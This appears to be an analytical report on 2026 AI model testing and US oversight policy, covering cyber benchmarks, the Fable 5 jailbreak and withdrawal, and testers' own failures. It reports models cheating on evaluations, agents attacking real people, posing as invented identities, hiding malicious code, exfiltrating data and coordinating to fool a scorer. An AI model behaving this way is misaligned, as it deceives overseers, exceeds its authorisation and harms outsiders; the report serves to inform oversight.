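| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average |

Converting scores into months of lag adds more uncertainty, because scores rise in jumps when developers release new models. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, a score of 151.6. That is between the scores of GPT-5 (150.0), released in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released that November. Two testers could agree on all three scores and still disagree about the lag, with one measuring eight months from GPT-5 and the other five months from Gemini 3 Pro.

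### Kimi K3, from two governments and a private rater

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of its hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The model must turn each flaw into a working attack and gets credit for steps along the way. K3 scored 32%. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

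The most serious outcome on ExploitBench is running code of the attacker's choice. K3 never achieved this in 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. If K3 had even a 10% chance of reaching this outcome on each task, it would miss it on all 41 only about once in 75 tries, so chance can't explain a gap this large. But K3's overall hacking score was less certain than other models' scores because it came from this one test.

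The institutes also tested K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, but it does show that K3 can complete the attack.

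The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone directs it to do so and gives it initial access. Real attacks may be harder because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

The institutes tested the American models with some of the public versions' safeguards switched off. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and once Moonshot published the model, the company could no longer monitor or ban people running their own copies. A weaker model that helps anyone may be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that refuses, so the ranking by capability could differ from the ranking by danger.

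K3 did much better in private ratings of general ability. It scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's index, the highest of any open-weight model, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. Artificial Analysis's *GPT-5.6 Terra vs DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424* gives OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra the same score on a slightly later version of the index. K3's score is consistent with the two institutes' findings, because the index covers nine tests of economically useful work, and K3 could be good at that work but poor at breaking into browsers.

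The index also changes over time. V4 Pro had 52 points in April, but Artificial Analysis (2026) put it at 44 in July, after revising the tests. An updated V4 Pro from August has since scored 23, probably because Artificial Analysis changed the index again. Anyone comparing scores from different months might think the model had become much worse.

*China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that in August a private American security firm said K3 had broken out of a British government testing environment and had insufficient controls on hacking. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that in October Moonshot said it had reduced the hacking ability of its next model, K3.1 Pro. Moonshot planned to publish that model too, so outsiders could test whether the reduction had worked.

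### How much computing power a test allows

Testers usually stop a model after it has read and written a set number of tokens, which are short pieces of text. This keeps tests affordable, but the model may reach the limit before it solves the task.

AISI and Irregular studied how token limits affect models' success in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. AISI raised its limit to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular used a similar limit. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after using more than 10 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by roughly the same amount, so each further gain cost more than the last. An average attempt cost only about $10, but a reliable result requires many tasks and several attempts at each.

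The effect is large for the best models. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured hacking tasks by how long they take a human expert, then estimated the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about two hours to about 14 for the strongest models. Progress over the previous year also looked about 60% steeper. Extra tokens helped most where a model could check its own work, such as by running code. On a test of healthcare conversations, they stopped helping early.

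The effect of a low token limit on comparisons between models is harder to predict. CAISI limited V4 and its rivals to the equivalent of 1 million tokens on PortBench and the hacking challenges, using a formula that weights some kinds of token more heavily than others. A higher limit would probably have raised every model's scores, but nobody has published a test of whether V4 would have gained more or less than GPT-5.5.

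AISI estimated that a simulated network attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4, so an attacker with $85 could run V4 about 70 times. Repeated attempts would help if V4 failed partly by chance, but not if it lacked a skill the attack required.

### Models that cheat in tests

Cheating can distort scores in the other direction. In AISI's hacking tests, a model must break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters, and rules limit what it may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts a model as cheating if it breaks those rules or takes a shortcut outside the task, such as searching the internet for the answer or attacking the software that runs the test.

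AISI used another AI model to look for cheating in the records of five American models. All five had attempted it. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates over 475 attempts for each model:

| Model | Attempts with detected cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

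The true rates may be higher because the monitoring model can miss cases. More capable models did not consistently cheat more. AISI suspects that training methods matter as well as ability.

When asked, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often did not mention it in the reasoning they wrote while working. In one case, AISI had accidentally set an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

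These figures count attempts to cheat, most of which may have failed. AISI's staff read the records behind its published results and believe that no successful cheating inflated them, though they can't rule out cases they missed. CAISI counted successful cheating instead. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, found that cheating had produced a passing result in at least 0.1% to 0.3% of task attempts on two public benchmarks, depending on the benchmark and the type of cheating. On an internal CAISI hacking test, the figure was 4.8%. Models had crashed that test's target computer by overloading it, instead of exploiting the particular flaw the test was meant to cover.

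Cheating at these rates could reverse the order of two models a point or two apart, but it is too rare to explain a gap as large as the one on PortBench. AISI's study included no Chinese models, so it is not evidence that cheating favoured either side.

### What more testing could settle

Researchers could test whether V4 had memorised public tests by writing new questions of the same kind and seeing whether its score fell more than other models' scores. AISI or a nonprofit could check CAISI's PortBench result without publishing the questions by running the test first with CAISI's agent software and then with DeepSeek's. If K3 attempted the simulated network attack 100 times and succeeded ten times, the plausible range for its success rate would narrow to about 5% to 18%.

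How much a maths contest should count compared with a hacking test depends on how the result will be used, and so does the choice between comparing models at equal cost or with equal numbers of tokens. More data can't settle either question. A company choosing a model for routine programming may care most about price and should test the version it would use, with the safeguards on. An official planning hospitals' defences needs to know how soon criminals will be able to download a model that hacks as well as today's best. If repairing the hospitals' networks takes six months, a lag of eight months leaves enough time, but four months is too short. V4's maths scores are irrelevant to that decision, and a general index that includes them could mislead.

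## The US government takes control of its institute's verdicts, April to November 2026

On 1 May 2026 CAISI published its scores for DeepSeek V4, so outsiders could check them for flaws. Less than six weeks later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing such reports. Over the summer the White House, the Commerce secretary and the National Security Agency (NSA) gained a say in which American models were too dangerous to release. An executive order and several letters document part of this change. The main evidence for much of the rest, including the instruction to stop publishing, is anonymous accounts given to journalists.

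### A director who lasted four days

Anthropic's Mythos Preview alarmed officials in April because it was so good at hacking. Anthropic let only about 40 organisations use it, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). One was reportedly the NSA, even though the NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", citing concerns about autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

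That month the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who had directed the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term. A Commerce official told Mitchell only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that Burns lost the job after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Mitchell writes that the department had not finished hiring Burns when it replaced him, but the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna wrote to the Commerce secretary that Burns was removed four days into the job (Khanna, 2026).

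Burns would have had a conflict of interest in judging models from Anthropic, his former employer, but the department could have kept him out of those decisions. A rule against hiring from the leading developers would exclude many of the people best able to test their models.

### What the June order says

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days, until 1 August, to set up two things. One was a classified test of how well AI models can hack, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting other officials. The other was a voluntary framework that would let developers:

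- ask whether a model they are developing is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
- help the government choose those partners.

The order sets a maximum of 30 days, counted back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. News reports often misdescribe this as a 30-day review before public release. The order also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

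| | CAISI's agreements with developers | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | CAISI | The NSA's director decides which models are covered |
| What they assess | Several kinds of ability, and safeguards | Hacking ability |
| Who sees the results | The developer and, for some models, the public | Developers and researchers, "as appropriate" |
| Must developers take part? | No | No |

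The order does not mention CAISI. It tells the lead agencies to consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency. CAISI could still test models under its own agreements, but the NSA now made the formal decision. A good argument for this is that the NSA knows more than most agencies about how real attackers break into networks. But a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

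The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not define a covered frontier model, provides no new money, and leaves unclear which organisations should do the technical work. It also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part.

### The instruction to stop publishing

The Wall Street Journal reported the halt on 9 June, citing unnamed sources. According to Gizmodo's summary, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put the executive order into effect. CAISI would continue testing models and sharing results inside the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman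 neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, telling the newspaper that many agencies contributed to the president's AI policy.

The reported reason was a growing fear that criminals or hostile states could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A public report might help them by showing which model is best at hacking or which safeguards are weakest. But CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had contained scores and comparisons rather than instructions, and Britain's AISI publishes much of its work while withholding the riskiest details. The danger is a good reason to edit reports but a weaker reason to stop publishing them.

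Ted Budd, a Republican senator who shared the administration's aim of beating China, objected to the halt in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June. Budd (2026) supported a role for the NSA but wanted CAISI to work alongside it and to publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help private researchers and testers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

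CAISI nevertheless published its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI in July. The administration does not seem to have explained why CAISI could publish it. K3 was a Chinese model that anyone would soon be able to download, so the public needed the warning quickly, and the report revealed no American developer's secrets. AISI could also have published its own findings if CAISI had not.

The assessment also showed American models well ahead. If officials release only the verdicts they like, readers will be misled even if every published report is accurate, just as they would be by a bond issuer that publishes only its highest rating. One report isn't enough to show that officials did this. Khanna complained in August that CAISI had also stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Trump's AI Action Plan had told CAISI to research this subject and publish evaluations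 "as appropriate", and findings about Chinese censorship were unlikely to embarrass the administration.

### Fable 5 is withdrawn after three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defending computer systems, while Fable 5 was available to everyone. Smaller AI systems, called classifiers, monitored Fable 5's conversations and blocked requests that looked like hacking. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous.

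Before the launch, the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None had found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. A source close to the company told Axios that the government knew about the planned release and did not object.

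On Thursday 11 June Amazon told officials that its researchers had got past the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies, which it does not name, also called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason not to raise a false alarm about the company's new product. It is unclear whose idea the test was. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one unnamed source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

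The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Officials told reporters they had spent hours trying to persuade the company. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take down both models, and would not describe the threat. Both accounts could be partly true, since officials might have spent hours asking for a withdrawal without detailing their evidence.

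At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce secretary. It required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The company could not reliably check its users' nationalities immediately, so it disconnected everybody. According to Nolan, this was the first time the United States had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. The MP Al Carns said British hospitals, companies and researchers were among those who lost access.

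Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. It warned that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)). But it gave no basis for believing that the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Semafor's unnamed sources said the government suspected that a group linked to China had already used Amazon's method. The sources did not say what the evidence was, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their talks.

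### What Amazon had found

Neither Amazon nor the government has published Amazon's report, so the public knows it mainly through people who disputed its importance. Anthropic showed a copy to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and once advised on an international agreement on exports of weapons and related technology. She told reporters that the researchers had given three Claude models batches of software with known flaws and asked them to look for security problems. Fable 5 refused at first, she said, and the researchers then used a manual, multi-step process to get scripts that could test whether a repair had worked.

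Anthropic said that Fable 5 identified several flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The company then gave the same tasks to other models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 could all find the flaws, and every model it tested could write the exploit, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5. If this is right, the bypass gave attackers no help they couldn't already get from other models.

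Moussouris called the restrictions "heavy handed" and joined dozens of other security experts in an open letter asking the government to "Free Fable". CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports their argument that other models could do the same things and were still on sale. Moussouris got the report from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in her conclusion. If the other experts relied on the same report or on her description of it, their signatures are weaker evidence than dozens of independent assessments would be. But anyone with the report and the other models could repeat Anthropic's comparison, and nobody in the government published test results that contradicted it.

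An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos. Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, so a wider bypass of Fable 5 could have released abilities that GPT-5.5 did not have. The government was concerned about what somebody might extract next, whereas Anthropic and the outside experts were assessing Amazon's existing results. Even if those results were as ordinary as Moussouris said, they would not show that Fable 5 was as safe as its rivals.

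A narrow bypass is only weak evidence of a wider one, since AISI had broken the safeguards of every system it had tested. Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a serious hidden weakness. If testers would always find a narrow bypass in a model with that weakness, but would also find one in 90% of models without it, then finding one raises the chance to only about 5.5%. This bypass was found within days of release, so it may deserve somewhat more weight than one that took months to find.

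Even a 5.5% chance might justify withdrawing a model if the possible loss were large enough. But a 5% chance would then almost certainly have justified objecting before the launch, and the government reportedly did not object. Officials may have become alarmed mainly because Anthropic seemed too relaxed. A source familiar with their thinking told Axios that the models would have stayed online if the company had moved to fix the fault or pause access instead of dismissing the problem.

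Personal distrust also affected how officials received the outside evidence. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials regarded a security expert enlisted by Anthropic as a "radical Democrat". The expert's politics had no bearing on whether Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit. A layperson may reasonably discount an expert chosen by one side of a dispute, but Anthropic's critics in the government could have settled the question by running the test.

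### The missing government evaluation

On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick asking for the technical evaluations behind the directive and the names of whoever had prepared them (Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether the government had tested other models against the same standard.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls, gave a partial answer at a House hearing. He said the directive "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". When a member asked whether the bureau had done that analysis, he said the job belonged to another part of the department and named CAISI (S&P Global (2026)). He also said that other departments had not reviewed the directive and did not need to.

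CAISI may well have tested Fable 5 before its release, since Anthropic says it worked with the US government on the safeguards. But the government has published no CAISI evaluation to support the directive. Lutnick's letter came less than a day after Amazon's call on Thursday evening, which left little time to check Amazon's results.

The only published account of CAISI's opinion comes from Anthropic. On 30 June the company wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that about the old safeguards, its technical judgment gave little support to a directive prompted by their failure. But this is Anthropic's own summary of a favourable verdict on its product, and because of the halt on publication, readers had no CAISI report to compare it with.

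### How access returned

Lutnick relaxed the controls in a letter dated 26 June. Approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 remained restricted. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick considered appropriate safeguards to be in place and kept the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls, citing an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

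Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for their tests. If Amazon's technique was as harmless as Anthropic says, this access was probably more useful to the government than the new classifier.

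Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google also began drafting a scale for the severity of a jailbreak. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily someone could find it. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first measure if other models could do the same work. Such a scale might have helped the two sides argue more precisely in June, but the companies drafting it would benefit from making it lenient.

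The directive's legal basis is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Fable 5's users receive its answers, not the model itself. Export rules have traditionally covered handing over technology, such as source code, rather than providing online access to it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the directive partly on these grounds. The government could reply that a foreign company can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers.

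The directive made the voluntary framework look less voluntary, whatever the courts decide. Kessler told the House that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they did not follow the executive order's path. The order's disclaimer of any power to require licences covered only its own section on AI models, and Lutnick had used a different law.

### OpenAI gets a request instead of an order

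Later in June, two White House offices, Cairncross's and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* attributes this to an unnamed source and describes it as the first such request before a launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees in a memo reported by The Information that officials were approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI agreed but said it did not want this to become the norm.

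The stated reason was the model's capability rather than any particular fault. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* cites an unnamed source who said that both OpenAI and the administration considered GPT-5.6 "on par" with Mythos. The White House had been able to preview the model, and Lutnick reportedly wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. But the government published no test results, so outsiders could not check how capable Mythos was or whether GPT-5.6 matched it.

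The request to OpenAI is some evidence against the suspicion that officials were simply punishing Anthropic, because they had no comparable quarrel with OpenAI. They still treated the companies unequally, making a request of OpenAI before its launch but giving Anthropic an order after its launch. OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the directive, and restricting a model that nobody yet depends on is much easier than recalling one. The limits did not last long, and *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026) shows that GPT-5.6 was competing with Fable 5 for ordinary subscribers by mid-July.

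Companies did not know which part of the government was in charge, according to Gold. The executive order gave the main decision to the NSA's director, but the Commerce Department had restricted Anthropic and White House offices had approached OpenAI.

### The framework that nobody could read

The voluntary framework might have resolved that confusion. A White House official told Semafor that the government had finished it by the 1 August deadline, but the main developers had not seen the details when officials invited them to a briefing on 4 August. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta attended. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News.

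The government has a good reason to keep the NSA's test questions secret, but not the rest of the framework, such as who carries out the review, how long it lasts and how a developer can dispute the result. A company that was not at the briefing could not decide whether to volunteer without knowing what the review involved.

Axios reported that the framework covered closed models, which developers keep on their own computers, but not open-weight ones. The likely aim was to avoid slowing American open-weight developers, such as Meta and Nvidia, as they competed with Chinese ones. Chinese companies would also have had little reason to submit their models to the NSA. But a review before release matters more for an open-weight model, because the government could not withdraw it with a letter like Lutnick's once people had downloaded it.

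Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, objected that a voluntary framework for closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies. Rasser wanted a predictable process set out in law. Anthropic had asked for much the same thing in June, saying the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process.

### British testers have to wait

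On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico, citing unnamed sources, reported that Cairncross's office had asked both companies not to share the new models with AISI until American officials had reviewed them. Kelly (2026) relays the report in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* and notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI. Neither company had confirmed the request when Kelly's article appeared.

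A senior American official defended it to Politico by saying that these were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". AISI had tested Mythos Preview in April and helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards before its June launch. Unless American testers finished first in both cases, the policy was newer than the official implied.

Putting American testers first would do little harm if AISI still received each model in time to test it before release. But if the American review used up the time before launch, Britain would learn about dangers only after the public had access. The United States would also lose a partly independent check on its own work. After June, AISI was the only one of the two institutes still regularly publishing its findings, so a delay for AISI also delayed what the public could learn.

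### A new name and an informal line to the White House

Fall resigned in July, three months after his appointment. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a Commerce official as saying the appointment was always meant to be temporary. However, the department's April announcement called Fall the "next Director", and the passage Mitchell quotes from it doesn't mention a time limit. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November.

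In the autumn CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The president had ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*, so the new name isn't evidence of a change in what the centre tests.

A change in who supervises the centre's staff would matter much more. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the government had recently asked officials at the centre to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff from reprisals. The story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), does not name the office. The White House did not answer specific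 questions about the centre. CAISSI formally remained part of the Commerce Department.

Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress findings to please technology companies. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered the centre's results, but outsiders would struggle to detect a change because they no longer see most results. In the Dorian affair, by contrast, the local forecast was already public.

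Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. This argument has some merit, since Casper and colleagues found that developers rarely responded publicly to serious warnings, and a tester with White House backing should be harder to ignore. Officials had already shown in June that they could restrict a model within a day. An institute that works in secret can also examine classified threats and speak frankly to officials without worrying that press coverage will help an attacker.

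By November, though, the extra support had not appeared. The centre had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, and no permanent director. The president's order had given the formal decision about dangerous models to the NSA. The centre's testers may still have had influence that outsiders could not see. Lutnick cited an evaluation when he lifted the controls on Anthropic, and he insisted on testing before GPT-5.6's release. But any gain in influence is much less well documented than the loss of public information.

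The government could keep the attack methods secret and still publish which model the centre tested, who did the work, how long they had and what they concluded. Congress could receive the full report in a classified briefing, which the four House members had offered to accept in June.

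## The testers' own reliability is questioned, July to November 2026

After CAISI's public reports mostly stopped in June 2026, outsiders relied more on AISI and METR to learn what new models could do. That summer both had to admit mistakes. Critics also accused METR of being too close to the companies it investigates, and OpenAI dismissed the employee who had been METR's technical contact there.

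### AISI's tests reach real people

In late July, AISI compared two of its simulated computer networks by setting agents built on seven models a hacking challenge, which it ran 122 times. To see how much the models could do at most, it gave them internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes what went wrong. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations, although nobody had told them to. AISI counted 19 such actions:

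| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are a poor estimate of how often each model would misbehave elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. One Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left.

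In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It posed as several invented people to pressure one of the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. A maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

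On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within an hour of noticing this, they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. AISI also halted all related evaluations and cut off its staff's access to the most capable models. The agents had been misbehaving since 25 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch this test as it ran.

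AISI admitted other mistakes. In some runs, its instructions wrongly led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge by permitted means. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it had been slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. It also had some warning from its study of cheating a week earlier, in which a model given an impossible task tried to get into AISI's systems. But bad instructions don't fully explain the July incident, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

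AISI promised tighter limits on internet access, monitoring that could block an action as it happened, and checks that every task had a legitimate solution. On 1 October AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. It had also begun testing for the same behaviour deliberately, and reported on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on software projects in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

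### How the disclosure affected AISI's standing

AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after the alert. It might not have been able to keep the incident secret for long, because the agent's posts were public and a maintainer had already seen the code. Two developers had just made similar admissions. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had reported that Claude models gained access to the systems of three organisations during tests. Still, AISI named the models, gave the number of runs and listed its own errors, all details that outsiders could not have found out.

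Thin evidence suggests that the disclosure did little harm to AISI's reputation. On 10 August members of Congress cited AISI's report as evidence about OpenAI's model in a letter to the company, published by the Office of Rep. Casar. They evidently trusted AISI's account of an accident in its own systems, though the account also suited their argument. The security newsletter Risky Bulletin, in *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*, took the growing number of incidents as a sign that developers had been right to call their models dangerous. Readers who reacted this way blamed the models more than the testers.

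AISI may have lost some freedom because of the incident. OpenAI said it would review how outsiders test its models and examine their requests for internet access, according to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks*. In September, American officials reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from AISI. One official's stated reason was that the companies were American, not that AISI had been careless. No published evidence links the request to the incident.

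The private testing firm Irregular had a similar accident on 29 July. A misconfiguration let OpenAI models it was testing reach the public internet, where they attacked a real website, mistaking it for part of the exercise. Irregular told OpenAI that the same test environment had produced related incidents with other developers' models. OpenAI, the firm's client, announced the accident on 4 August, whereas AISI reported its own. If the public has to rely on clients to disclose testers' accidents, a client can decide how much to reveal, and may prefer to say little when its own model was involved.

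### Intruders at METR

Testers hold keys to models that nobody else can use, which makes them targets for theft. On 31 August, METR (2026) described two attempts. In March a researcher had put a program online with a faulty login check, and an intruder used it to steal a key to METR's account with an AI developer. Over three weeks the intruder used about $600,000 worth of computing on public models. METR did not notice, partly because its own tests use so much computing and partly because the developer had given it the credits free, so there was no bill to check.

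In May another group searched METR's systems for weaknesses, apparently hoping to reach unreleased models. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left some confidential model data accessible through a bug on its website. An independent researcher found and reported the bug. METR saw no sign that the attackers had found it too.

METR told the affected developer about the theft once it had found the source, but took about five months to tell the public. The delay matters less than it would have at AISI, because METR found no harm beyond the developer that supplied the credits. Before publishing its account, METR also showed it to several of the AI companies it works with and made minor wording changes after they commented. The companies had a legitimate interest in protecting their secrets, but readers cannot see what METR changed. METR has since hired a head of security and separated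 its public website from its internal systems.

### METR investigates at OpenAI's invitation

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about what the agents had done and why, according to the investigators' report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI requested one of the seven, on whether the test itself had contributed, and set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July.

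The agents had been attempting ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of which were impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got them. They attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many news reports had said instead that they were trying to steal the answers.

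This finding matters for preventing another attack, because locking away the answers would not have removed the agents' motive. It came from records that only OpenAI could supply. For their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts of what agents had done and thought. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and provided more, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators estimated that these covered just over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

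Their agreement with OpenAI did not allow the investigators to examine the agents' use of unauthorised message boards, which began in May, or the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. They also could not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or whether it had responded well. The public could learn from their report what the agents had done, but not whether OpenAI had been careless. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions that other advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped to validate its key findings. The investigators did not see that report before OpenAI published it and could not vouch for it.

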